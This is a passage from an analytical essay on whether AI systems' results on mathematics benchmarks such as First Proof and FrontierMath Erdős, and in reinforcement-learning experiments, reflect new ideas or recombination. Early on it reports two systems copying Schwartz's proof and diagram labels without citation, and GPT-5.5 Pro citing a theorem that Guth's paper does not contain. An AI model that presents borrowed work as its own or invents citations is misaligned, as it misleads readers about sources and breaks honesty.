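The referees of the second batch also assessed whether each solution contained new ideas. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best when a problem was structurally similar to published results. The clearest case was a problem from Richard Schwartz, whose 2025 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* proves that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. He posed a version about a different class of maps so that a system could not simply apply his theorem. He thought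 a good graduate student who knew his proof would solve it fairly quickly, but someone who did not know it might need years.

Three systems solved the problem, all by reusing the argument from Schwartz's proof. Two of them copied even the labels of his diagram without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human submission of this kind would have been flagged as plagiarism. The problem was fresh, but the main idea of the solutions had already been published. ProofCouncil's version still included a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

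A probability problem had almost the opposite outcome. Some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each weight has a coin that lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the weights of the coins that land heads add up to at least p with probability at least p. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, for example, at least two coins must land heads for the total to reach 0.4. The chance of that is 3p² − 2p³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 fails. Similar examples rule out every value above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1.

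The hard cases are those where p is at most 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, connected it to a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers and used a partial result on that conjecture to settle every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed this connection. It proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, which mathematicians already knew, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6, which appears to be new. The referees passed the solution and called its content genuinely novel.

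ProofCouncil also solved a problem that had taken the three people who contributed it four to five weeks. The task was to decide whether a string under constant random disturbance can have more than one long-run pattern of behaviour when an extra force acts only where the string's height is exactly zero. The contributors thought this force too irregular for the classical methods. ProofCouncil controlled it with a known tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, and could then use a classical type of argument to prove that there is at most one pattern. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and it established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did. They judged it novel even though both main ingredients were known, which makes it a good example of a new combination of known methods that specialists value.

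The time a problem took its contributors did not reliably predict whether a system would solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the work behind a problem about lattices, and believed that their argument was rather novel. GPT-5.5 Pro found a complete proof with the same general strategy for $11. It could not have copied their argument, which was unpublished. Yet no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it. ProofCouncil's attempt included some of Guth's ideas but not the most novel one. GPT-5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

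The systems could sometimes work with unfamiliar definitions. Sucharit Sarkar's problem concerned an object that his team had just invented, and he expected the hard part to be understanding it. All four systems solved the problem by finding counterexamples. But his team had also needed only a few hours to solve it, so it tested the ability to understand a new concept more than the ability to find a deep argument.

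Missing citations make originality harder to assess, because a reader who doesn't know the literature may credit a borrowed idea to the model. In the third batch, First Proof found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. This was a substantial improvement, but referees still have to do much of the work of tracing ideas.

### FrontierMath Erdős

The contributors to First Proof know that each of its problems has a short proof. But the 68 problems of FrontierMath Erdős had no known solution when Adamczewski and Bloom chose them in August 2026. A system can try each problem only once, and it may spend up to $300 and work for up to 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A program then checks that the proof establishes exactly the required statement, so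 no referee has to judge whether it is correct.

GPT-6 Astra's 3% came from two problems. A pre-release version disproved one conjecture about colouring infinite graphs and proved another about prime factors. The four models that solved none were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Yet Astra scored about 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath.

The proof about prime factors is better evidence of reasoning than the score. It concerns the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n. Erdős later asked for any faster rate, and Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. In four attempts, some of them outside the benchmark, Astra produced what appear to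 be three different proofs with three different rates, which is hard to explain as the recall of one overlooked argument.

### Why Astra scored 98% on one test and 3% on the other

Difficulty is the simplest explanation for the contrast. Whoever writes a Tier 4 question has already solved it, while most of Bloom's problems have received a lot of attention for decades. Bloom also selected only problems that AI had not yet solved, which lowers the score a little. He estimates that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. If Astra could have solved all of those, adding them would raise its score only to 7–10%.

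A larger budget helps only a little. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), further attempts with larger budgets and various harness settings brought Astra's total to five problems, or 7%, at a cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed, so the average chance of success per attempt is probably below 2%. Even in the official run, Astra had a larger budget than Epoch AI intended, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and Epoch AI used those of a cheaper model. Each unsuccessful attempt in that run actually cost between $545 and $572.

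The requirement to write proofs in Lean could matter much more. OpenAI's proof about the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version required 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on. A model that found such a proof would have little chance of formalising it for $300. Tier 4 requires only the final answer, so a model can score without proving anything. The Lean requirement should favour elementary solutions, and at least three of Astra's five solutions are elementary or short. Epoch AI could measure the requirement's effect by letting models submit ordinary proofs of the same problems and having specialists referee them.

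Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is a reason to doubt that the Erdős problems differ from the Tier 4 questions in needing new methods. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined in pairs by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture, from 1962, is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, as long as n is at least k. For k = 3, this means that if a graph has more than n/2 edges, two of them must share a point.

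For every ordering of a graph's n points, Astra's proof counts the edges at the first point, then adds up these counts. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge has two ends and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orderings. The proof then shows by induction that if the graph does not contain a given tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges must contain the tree.

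Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof surprisingly short and elegant. Counting something exactly and then bounding it another way is standard in combinatorics, although the induction may contain an idea that specialists had not seen. Experts can evidently fail to prove a conjecture for 64 years even when a proof exists that needs no elaborate new theory. Bloom considers another of the five solutions much harder and says it will take time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

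Other people then solved more of the problems. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, and many of these came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October. OpenAI's results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each, so spending far more per problem was not the main reason for its success. OpenAI may have used a better model, and it did not have to produce every proof in Lean within a fixed budget. The low August scores were therefore a poor guide to how many of these problems AI could solve. The difficulty of the problems and the need to formalise proofs explain the contrast with Tier 4 better than a general inability to find new methods, but the scores don't show how much difficulty and formalisation each contributed.

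### Tao's objections to announced successes

Benchmarks like these are unusual because their results include failures. Tao argues that most public evidence about AI in mathematics has a severe reporting bias, because people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used, how much people guided the model or how much of the solution was already in the literature. He also says that commercial incentives distort the evidence, and that people confuse whether AI can do something with whether they want it to. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies seldom give different models the same problems.

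Tao cites First Proof as an independent assessment of what AI can do with genuinely new mathematics. He helped to supervise one of the harnesses in its second batch. Its prompts, costs, solutions and referees' reports are all public, which is far more than the companies' announcements disclose.

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and that the model fully solved 63% of the 372. That is about 234 complete solutions, a very large number of theorems, but only 6% of the problems attempted. Someone who saw only the successes could not have worked out that rate. OpenAI published the prompts, with a summary of the model's attempts, for only ten of the results.

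Some of Tao's objections apply less to the release than others. The release included complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, and a correct proof remains correct even if other attempts failed. But failures matter to any claim about general ability. A model that solves 6% of the problems it tries may have methods that work only on that 6%, and the list of solved problems does not show what distinguishes them from the rest.

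### Which ideas were new

The solution of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was the first that many mathematicians considered a major result. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that a suitably scaled square grid is essentially the best way to arrange points so that many pairs are exactly one unit apart. Grids do well because of number theory. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², each point well inside a grid has 12 others at distance exactly 5: four along the rows and columns, and eight that lie 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes these distances 1. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs.

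OpenAI's model found less symmetric patterns with many more pairs. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* notes that the construction uses advanced number theory. The theorem that made formalisation so laborious was already known, and so was the link between number theory and the original grids. The new part was a way of using much deeper number theory to place points in the plane. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week human researchers had adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. This adaptation is better evidence of a new method than the problem's fame, because specialists found something in the proof that they could use elsewhere and had not been using. The method could still have come from an earlier source that everyone had missed.

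The October release included a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. These zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every real part is exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin, narrowing regions at the edges of this strip. The model proved that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that bound is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the Riemann hypothesis.

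Judgements of its originality differ. The 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after certain multiples are removed, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues tentatively repeat a social media verdict of "nothing much". They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". These views could both be right, because Calegari's is about the theorem and the social media verdict is about the method. Whether the proof is more than large-scale recombination depends on whether joining the two methods required an idea that neither suggested.

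The origin of one idea is much clearer in two other solutions in the release, to problems 207 and 335, because its inventor, Roman Sauer, recognised it. A favourite trick of his for studying manifolds (spaces that look flat at close range, like the surface of a ball) is to replace the manifold with a layered object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says that both solutions use this trick and two papers that rely on it. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and the two problems as different as they could be.

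Sauer's account fits the recombination claim closely. He describes the model applying a known method in two distant places where nobody had used it. He also says that mathematicians themselves proverbially have only a few tricks, which they reuse. But he was writing within days of the release, and he identifies one ingredient of each proof without saying that the rest was familiar.

Broader verdicts deserve less weight. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, but in the same sentence he anticipates a time when the relevant mathematicians will have understood them. Tao points out that AI proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the most novel ones, so even specialists may need a long time to find the new ideas.

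### Counting solved problems

The pace did not slow after October. According to djbinder (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the analysis that recounts this, also ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

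This count avoids one of Tao's objections because the ranking does not depend on which successes a company chose to announce, but it does not give a success rate per attempt. Ranking by mentions also favours problems with a large literature, which gives a model more partial results and methods to draw on. The count therefore shows that models can now solve some famous problems that had long gone unsolved, but it is weaker evidence of how they perform in subjects where little has been published.

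djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A search program can look for a counterexample by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover every case, so a large share of counterexamples would have suggested that AI relies on brute force. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 78 out of 372, or 21%. These figures overlap, because some of the same results appear in both.

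The finding shows that AI does not succeed only by searching for counterexamples. It does not measure originality, because whether a result is a counterexample or a general proof is a poor guide to how hard its ideas were to find. For example, the counterexample that answers the unit distance problem depends on deep number theory, while the Erdős–Sós conjecture is a general statement with a short counting proof.

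## Training experiments that control what the model has seen

Outsiders cannot measure how much Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture differs from the papers in its training data, because commercial developers do not disclose what they train on. Researchers can work around this by further training an open model on problems they generate, then testing it on problems that differ from those in a known way. If the model fails, they know what the additional training left out. But they rarely control the model's original training on web text, so the model may have already learned a method that is missing from the additional problems.

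### Three kinds of new problem in OMEGA

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 problem generators for *OMEGA*, covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator produces problems that call for one strategy, at an adjustable difficulty, and computes their answers. The problems require about as much mathematical knowledge as the AIME.

OMEGA's test problems differ from its training problems in three ways, which test exploratory, compositional and transformative generalisation. The team adapted these categories from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's types of creativity: exploring what an established way of thinking allows, combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and changing the way of thinking so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

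In an exploratory test, the model has to use the same procedure as in the training problems, but for longer. One training problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961, the largest whole number that divides both. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until there is no remainder. Dividing 21,385 by 2,961 leaves 658, and dividing 2,961 by 658 leaves 329. Since 658 is exactly 2 × 329, the answer is 329. The training problems use numbers of at most 12 digits and the test uses numbers of 15 to 20, so the model has to do more and longer divisions.

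In a compositional test, the model practises two skills separately and is then given a problem that needs both. For example, the skills might be finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials, the values of x at which they equal zero. The test problem is then to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

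A transformative test resembles the training problems, but the practised method becomes impractical. One training problem asks how many different five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Counting by the number of c's gives 40 words with three, 60 with two and 30 with one, or 130 in total. The test asks how many words of length n can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Here it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words, then subtract the three that exceed the limit by repeating one letter n times. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3, which is 240 for n = 5.

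### What the small model learned

For each test, the team separately trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems. For the exploratory tests, they trained the model on the two easiest levels and then tested it on the third.

The model's accuracy on logic puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house, started at 30%. It rose by 61 percentage points on new puzzles as hard as those it had trained on and by 53 on harder ones, so most of the improvement carried over. In geometry, where accuracy started below 15%, it rose by 31 points on problems of the training difficulty and by 8 on harder ones. Accuracy on longer greatest-common-divisor problems rose from 6% to 10%, although Euclid's method is the same at any length. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen too little geometry in its original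 training for rewards to bring out good strategies.

The compositional results were weaker. The model often became good at the separate skills, with accuracy on polygon rotation problems rising nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were about 6 points or less, and the polynomial problems did not improve. The best result was a rise from 5% to 20% on problems that combined polygon rotation with counting letter patterns. When the team replaced both skills with less relevant ones, accuracy fell slightly.

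On most transformative tests, accuracy stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model's solutions showed that it had only applied the practised method to easy variants. In another setting, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%. The model had practised a routine calculation for finding the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. The test used large matrices of ones and zeros arranged like a chessboard. Their rows alternate between two patterns, so the rank is 2 whatever the size. Practising the calculation seems to have made the model less likely to notice this.

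Each compositional or transformative test had only 20 to 50 problems, so one problem changes the score by 2 to 5 percentage points. A model that solved none of 20 could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. The small gains are therefore uncertain, but the difference between scores on the separate skills and on the combined problems is too large and consistent to be chance.

The problems also limit what the failures show. The polynomial example requires more than combining two practised skills. The model had practised finding real roots, but the shared factor x² + 1 has none. A model that correctly found every real root would get 1 for the first polynomial and 2 and −2 for the second, and might conclude that they had no common factor.

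The transformative tests require less than Boden's third type of creativity. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a textbook technique that probably appeared in the model's original training data. The model's failure suggests that it was poor at choosing a known method when its recent training favored another. The test does not show whether it could find a method that was new to it.

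### Practice at combining skills

None of OMEGA's training problems required the model to combine the two skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that this explains the poor compositional results. They taught Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings of letters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, and their definitions never appeared after this first stage, so the model had to remember what each function did.

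One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another puts letters in alphabetical order. Removing repeats from "banana" and then sorting gives "aaabnn", while sorting first and then removing repeats gives "abn". A model applying several functions must therefore follow the right order and keep track of the string after each one. In the second stage, the team divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group with reinforcement learning and tested it on the other.

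After practising only single functions, the model applied a single function correctly about 90% of the time. If solving a pair took only two correct applications, it should have solved about 81% of pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%, and almost no chains of three. Practice on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on new pairs, about 30% on chains of three and 15% on chains of four, even though the model had never practised a chain longer than two. On chains of three, the model that had practised only single functions ignored the combination more than half the time. After practice on pairs, it never ignored the combination, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

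Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent, since the original model often catches up if it gets enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues saw the original model catch up on single functions and pairs. On chains of five, however, the model trained on single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

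Practice on strings also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic of Countdown solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Practice at combining string functions raised that to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown, while practice on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

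### Learning to solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it could not carry out before. Some of them also worked on OMEGA. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on their tapes. The team invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new families of puzzles, so no model could have trained on solutions in that language.

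In one family, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions did not improve the model, because it never produced one. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each tape a factory handled correctly, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then jumped, and by the end of training it could solve the whole family.

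This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than improve what a model already does. But the factories resemble finite-state automata, a standard computer science tool that can track how much of a pattern has appeared so far, so the model may have learned to express a textbook idea in an unfamiliar language. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit did not help, and the model never found a complete solution.

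Another part of DELTA asks for programs that simulate balls bouncing inside containers. The model practised one feature at a time, such as gravity or moving containers. Its accuracy on combinations it had not practised rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. It still almost never solved problems with special starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly. DELTA's results therefore match OMEGA's on transformative tests but not on combining skills.

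### Why the experiments disagree

Two studies help explain the disagreement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training on single steps with training on whole tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a similar comparison using mathematics problems joined together.

| Experiment | Parameters | Practice on combined problems | How the skills fit together | Result on new combinations |
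|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | 7 billion | No | The solver has to merge two strategies | Little change; 15 points at best |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8 billion | Pairs | Each result feeds the next step | About 30% on chains of three; near zero without pairs |
| DELTA, bouncing balls | 4 billion | No | The program joins separate pieces of code | 60–70%, from near zero |
| He and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | With and without | Chains, and branches that later merge | Large gains only with combined practice |
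| *Composition-RL* | 4 to 30 billion | With and without | One answer feeds the next problem | 10 to 29 points better with combined practice |

The clearest difference comes from training on combined steps. In one task that He and colleagues used, the model starts with the list 1, 2, 3 and counts positions from 0. It inserts 4 at position 2 (giving 1, 2, 4, 3), deletes the item at position 0 (2, 4, 3) and inserts 5 at position 1 (2, 5, 4, 3). Training on whole sequences like this improved performance on them and usually on the single steps too, while training on single insertions and deletions gave little or no improvement on the sequences.

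To explain the result mathematically, they prove that a model with an error rate of ε on single steps has at most a C × ε chance of failing a whole task, where C measures how well practice on single steps covers the situations that arise during the task. C is at least the number of steps, so for 30 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is at least 30%. It is higher if the later steps begin from states that single-step practice seldom includes. A model also cannot do well on whole tasks without getting the first step right, and that step is itself a single-step problem.

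Reinforcement learning also needs occasional successes to reward. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five calculations only if its earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples it did not improve, even though it could do each calculation separately. The paper describes this as in tension with the results on string functions. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could already solve given enough attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a batch of 16 will contain at least one correct attempt 81% of the time. At 0.1%, that falls to less than 2%, and the model gets almost nothing to learn from.

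*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same obstacle on chains of four string functions, where reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. Supervised training on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40% on one set of functions and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% and 61%. Most of the final ability therefore came from the supervised stage. This counts against a second conclusion of Yuan and colleagues, who found that a model trained only to imitate correct solutions to pairs reached just 15% on new pairs. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, also found reinforcement learning better than imitation, which tended to overfit the most frequent combinations. The quality of the examples may matter as much as the training method.

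Neither explanation accounts for the result in DELTA, where the model combined features it had practised only separately. Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute this to the way programs fit together. A programmer can often write code for gravity and for a moving container and then join the two, whereas a mathematician may have to invent a new step to connect two strategies. Even a program with a single feature has to combine motion, collisions and timing, so the model may have practised combining elements even on problems labelled as having one feature.

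The number of steps is also a poor guide to a combination's difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), a study of Countdown, found that models could reuse parts of solutions in arrangements they had not practised. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and had lasting trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)). An average over all combinations can hide such weaknesses.

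### From small models to leading systems

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but *Composition-RL* used models of up to 30 billion. It joined mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, trained models on pairs and tested them on chains of three. Training on pairs rather than the original problems raised accuracy on these chains from 40% to 69% at 4 billion parameters, from 46% to 74% at 8 billion, from 70% to 80% at 14 billion and from 58% to 78% at 30 billion. The benefit persisted in larger models but did not change steadily with size.

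Failures in these experiments are harder to generalize to other models. Sun, Hu and colleagues also gave their compositional and transformative problems to four much stronger models from early 2025, without training them on OMEGA. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini did well on some compositional problems, including those on matrix rank and polynomials, but all four models struggled with some transformative ones. On the medium-difficulty Manufactoria puzzles, Sun, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 had some success while the other models scored close to zero. A score of zero can therefore reflect a model's existing skills or its training rather than a limit on language models in general.

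Two models with the same accuracy can also respond differently to the same training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that lacked habits such as checking a step or backtracking improved less from reinforcement learning. Training them beforehand on text rich in such reasoning substantially increased their gains. Leading systems have had far more varied training than Qwen2.5-7B had in OMEGA, and olympiad problems alone would give them plenty of practice at combining methods. OMEGA's poor compositional results are therefore weak evidence of how Astra combines methods. OMEGA's near-zero transformative results are also weaker evidence about leading systems than the unit distance proof, which contained a technique that specialists could use elsewhere.

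The successes need similar caution because string functions have exact definitions and each problem specifies which functions to use and in what order. In research, choosing the methods is often most of the work. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may not capture reasoning in which skills are harder to separate. The experiments support the conclusion that if a leading system has the component skills and has practised combining some of them, it can probably combine others in new ways, but they do not show which skills a commercial model has.

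### Why success at combining fits both accounts

A sceptic who thinks that models only recombine known methods can accept all the positive results on composition. In these experiments, researchers supply the methods and test whether the model can join them, so the sceptic would expect success. Success also counts as general reasoning in the weak sense, because a new chain of known functions is a new problem of a known kind. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses 24 of the string functions, argues that reinforcement learning improves performance on unfamiliar tasks because models learn to recombine familiar steps.

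The results count against the claim that models fill in a single template, since no single practised example supplies the solution to a chain of four functions. The Countdown result also goes slightly beyond the weak sense, because practice at one kind of task improved performance on another, though only when the model already knew the second task's basic skills. He and colleagues likewise found only modest improvement when a task needed skills that the practice had not covered, such as working in several dimensions. A general skill of combining methods would help a model in many subjects, but only if it already knew the methods each one required.

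Researchers could use OMEGA's word-counting problem to gather evidence about the strong sense by removing every example of counting by subtraction from a model's original training data, then checking whether the model could still find the argument for 3ⁿ − 3. Like Sarnak's AlphaZero Test, this would require training a system from scratch, which would take far more computation than an OMEGA run of about 12 hours on 32 processors.

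## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each case involves a trade-off. Training experiments control some of what a model has practised, but they mostly use small models. Olympiads and research problems test the best models without controlling what they have practised. The last column of the table refers to Kane's four inferences (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implication), which lead from a model's marks to a claim about its ability.

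| Case | Why the problems are fresh | Scoring | Control over familiarity | Range of subjects | Inferences supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical olympiads | Written after training | Experts mark whole proofs | Juries reject problems like earlier ones, but not familiar methods | School mathematics | Scoring; generalisation, weakly |
| ICPC programming contest | Written after training | Secret test data | Little beyond the newness of the problems | Contest programming | Scoring; a short extrapolation from mathematics |
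| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Private, with some held back from OpenAI | Final answer only | Depends on what each author has read | Specialist mathematics | Generalisation |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Private games, unlike the public ones | Moves compared with a human baseline | No instructions or facts to recall, but developers can practise on invented games | Small turn-based games | Generalisation; some extrapolation |
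| First Proof | Unpublished proofs | Specialist referees | Organisers and referees look for published sources | Research mathematics | Scoring; generalisation, weakly |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No known solution | Lean checks the proof | Bloom chose problems likely to need new ideas | Erdős's open problems | Scoring; extrapolation to unsolved problems |
| Training experiments | Generated by programs | Mostly automatic | Strong for the added training, usually weak for the original | Mostly artificial tasks | Extrapolation, for small models |

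Scoring is the least disputed inference. Referees, secret test data and Lean give good reason to trust that a solution is correct, whereas a correct final answer on FrontierMath can depend on an unproved step. No case by itself supports the implication inference. Four of the seven rows are about mathematics, and contest programming uses much of the same mathematics, so the cases provide less varied evidence than seven unrelated tests would.

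The cases differ most in how well they control for familiarity with the problems, and the training experiments do this best. Juries and authors can reject a problem only if they notice that it resembles an earlier one, and referees who look for borrowed ideas afterwards can miss resemblances too.

### Hard for people or unfamiliar to models

A model that depends on templates should fail where the methods are unfamiliar, even on problems that people find easy. This is difficult to test because problems people find hard also tend to need less familiar methods. Epoch AI found that 2025 models were less accurate on American and international contest problems that were harder for people. It also reported that Deep Think solved about half of the easiest tier of FrontierMath and fewer problems as the tiers got harder.

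The match between what people and models find difficult is far from exact. *RIDE* (2025) compares human difficulty ratings with the average accuracy of language models and reports a rank correlation of −0.52, where −1 would mean that models always did worse on the problems people rated harder. The square of this figure suggests that human difficulty accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how the problems rank by model accuracy. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) sorts undergraduate contest problems into six levels. Models did worst on the top two levels but did better on level 4 than on level 3, perhaps because people overrate the difficulty of problems that need long calculations or a lot of recall.

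On tests with pictures, the order of difficulty for models differs more from the order for humans. *M3Kang* (2026) found no significant correlation between models and young students on a visual mathematics contest. Most models did better on picture problems from the higher levels. One explanation is that models can reason through advanced geometry without the picture, while easier questions may depend on seeing it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on MathArena's newer tests, found that models often go wrong when they have to reason directly about an image instead of translating it into text first.

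The best evidence for familiarity comes from LiveCodeBench Pro, because there familiarity and human difficulty predict different results. Its greedy problems had an average Codeforces difficulty of 1,708, and its ad hoc problems, which fit no standard category, averaged 1,578. Problems about segment trees, a data structure for answering questions about parts of a list, averaged 2,629, and dynamic programming problems averaged 2,431. If human difficulty determined how well models did, they should have found the greedy and ad hoc problems easier. Yet most models' ratings fell below 1,500 on those types, while o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level on segment trees and dynamic programming. Human contestants' ratings varied less across types. LiveCodeBench Pro points out that code templates for structures such as segment trees appear word for word in training data.

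These models date from early 2025, and unfamiliar methods do not explain all their weaknesses. They also did badly on problems that require checking many separate cases, often because they missed an unusual one, which is more like carelessness than unfamiliarity with a method. Outside mathematics, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* that models struggled more than people with Japanese quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry. This supports the view that coverage matters for facts, but does not test whether it matters for methods.

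A problem can also be hard for people because it is tedious. Scientific American reports that in First Proof's second batch, a system used a strategy that the people who set the problem had identified but found too tedious to pursue, so its success took persistence more than originality. In other cases, the reason people struggle is unclear. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgements, and found that models were generally more accurate on puzzles where more of those judgements were correct. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three judgements got wrong, and the researchers could find no single cause when they reviewed those puzzles by hand.

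Human difficulty is therefore a reasonable first guess about where a model will fail, and unfamiliar methods explain some of the exceptions.

### Whether early failures lasted

Most of the failures that people have retested have shrunk quickly. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%. In August 2025, the MathArena team collected 12 numerical-answer contest problems that every model they tested had failed. By May 2026, the best model scored 80% on them.

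The second comparison somewhat overstates the progress. The problems had been public for months, so newer models may have trained on their solutions. The problems were also chosen because every model had failed them, and the same models would probably have solved some of them on another try. The USAMO comparison avoids both difficulties because the 2026 problems were new, although OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 dates from the month after the contest.

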